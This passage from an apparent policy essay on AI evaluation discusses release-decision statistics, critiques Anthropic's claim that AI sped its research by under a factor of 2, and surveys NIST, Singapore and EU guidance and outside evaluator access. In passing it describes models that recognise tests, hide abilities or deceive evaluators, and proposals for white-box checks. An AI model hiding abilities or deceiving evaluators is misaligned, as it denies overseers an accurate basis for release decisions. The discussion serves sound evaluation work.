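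The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the harm were \$500 million instead of \$5 billion, the threshold would be 9%, and 30 failures would be enough in either column. If the initial probability of danger were 5% instead of 20%, the probability after 60 failures would be 0.5% instead of 2.5%, which also favours release. Readers can see which disagreement matters if a report states these assumptions, but not if it gives only the conclusion "no evidence of dangerous ability".

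Success in the test can also be misleading. If a grader wrongly marks a failed attack as a success, the developer may spend \$50 million delaying a harmless model. Reading the transcript of an unexpected success costs very little by comparison.

### A claim in Anthropic's risk report

Developers make claims about the limits of their models in system cards and risk reports. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. This claim puts an upper limit on ability, so it should meet much the same requirements as a claim that a model cannot do something.

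Elicitation was probably good, because Anthropic's own researchers use the models every day and have strong reasons to use them well. There is no obvious easier task that could rule out a large speedup. But the claim fails because the upper 95% confidence limit would almost certainly have been above 2. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered a higher value plausible.

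Anthropic's August claim also left little or no margin for newer models. Zvi quotes Cotra, who read METR's November report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her reading shows that the claim was a poor guide to what the company's models could do even a few months later. It doesn't show that the claim was false in August, because METR's data included models that Anthropic finished after the August report.

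A better statement would have shown readers that the threshold was close: "our central estimate is just under 2, values above 2 are plausible, and we expect the estimate to rise with newer models".

### What official guidance asks for

AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, is voluntary and intended for technical staff at organisations that test or use AI systems. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. It doesn't seem to have published a final version.

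The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft advises evaluators to consider external validity (whether results hold outside the test), give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid overgeneralising. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also suggests publishing results for individual items and, as an emerging practice, transcripts. It warns that the statistical analysis may leave out the effects of factors such as prompt format.

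The Princeton researchers support the draft's advice to qualify claims. They also want reports to state whether a person will supervise the system, and they don't think a single run should count as evidence of reliable ability. They recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average, because a system that rarely fails can still be unacceptable if its failures are catastrophic.

Other guidance covers different types of evaluation. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government institutes, gives advice on automated tests but leaves out the interpretation of results and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. NIST (2026) took comments from August to October on a broader testing framework called TEVV-Athlon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft on measuring how much AI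 helps people, the subject of the biology and programming trials. NIST published it on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with the decision to release a model. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity (results that don't come from mistakes in the method), external validity and reproducibility. They also commit to eliciting a model's capabilities strongly enough to match what likely misusers could do and to reduce the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. Independent evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions, such as when a developer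 can't find qualified ones.

The code also requires developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This margin should allow for weak elicitation and for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, but developers choose its size. Two companies could therefore follow the code, get the same test results and make opposite decisions. If companies published their margins and the reasons for them, outsiders could compare their choices.

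### Access is not yet evidence

By September 2026, leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of that access useful.

In METR's study at Anthropic, access improved METR's own judgment more than it helped readers check that judgment, because of Anthropic's redactions. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants companies to compete to publish data on how well AI performs in their own research, as OpenAI has begun to do.

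Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access to deal with models that recognise tests. This access lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It would help with the 10% chance of hidden ability in the release example, which no number of ordinary attempts could reduce. The evaluators would first have to show that their method works, for example on models trained to hide an ability.

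Companies and evaluators could also agree in advance which questions the study will answer, which tests the evaluators may run and which results they may publish, whatever the outcome. Where details have to stay secret, a second team could examine the same material without knowing the first team's conclusion. If both teams estimated the acceleration at about 2, readers who never saw the data would still have better evidence than one team's judgment.
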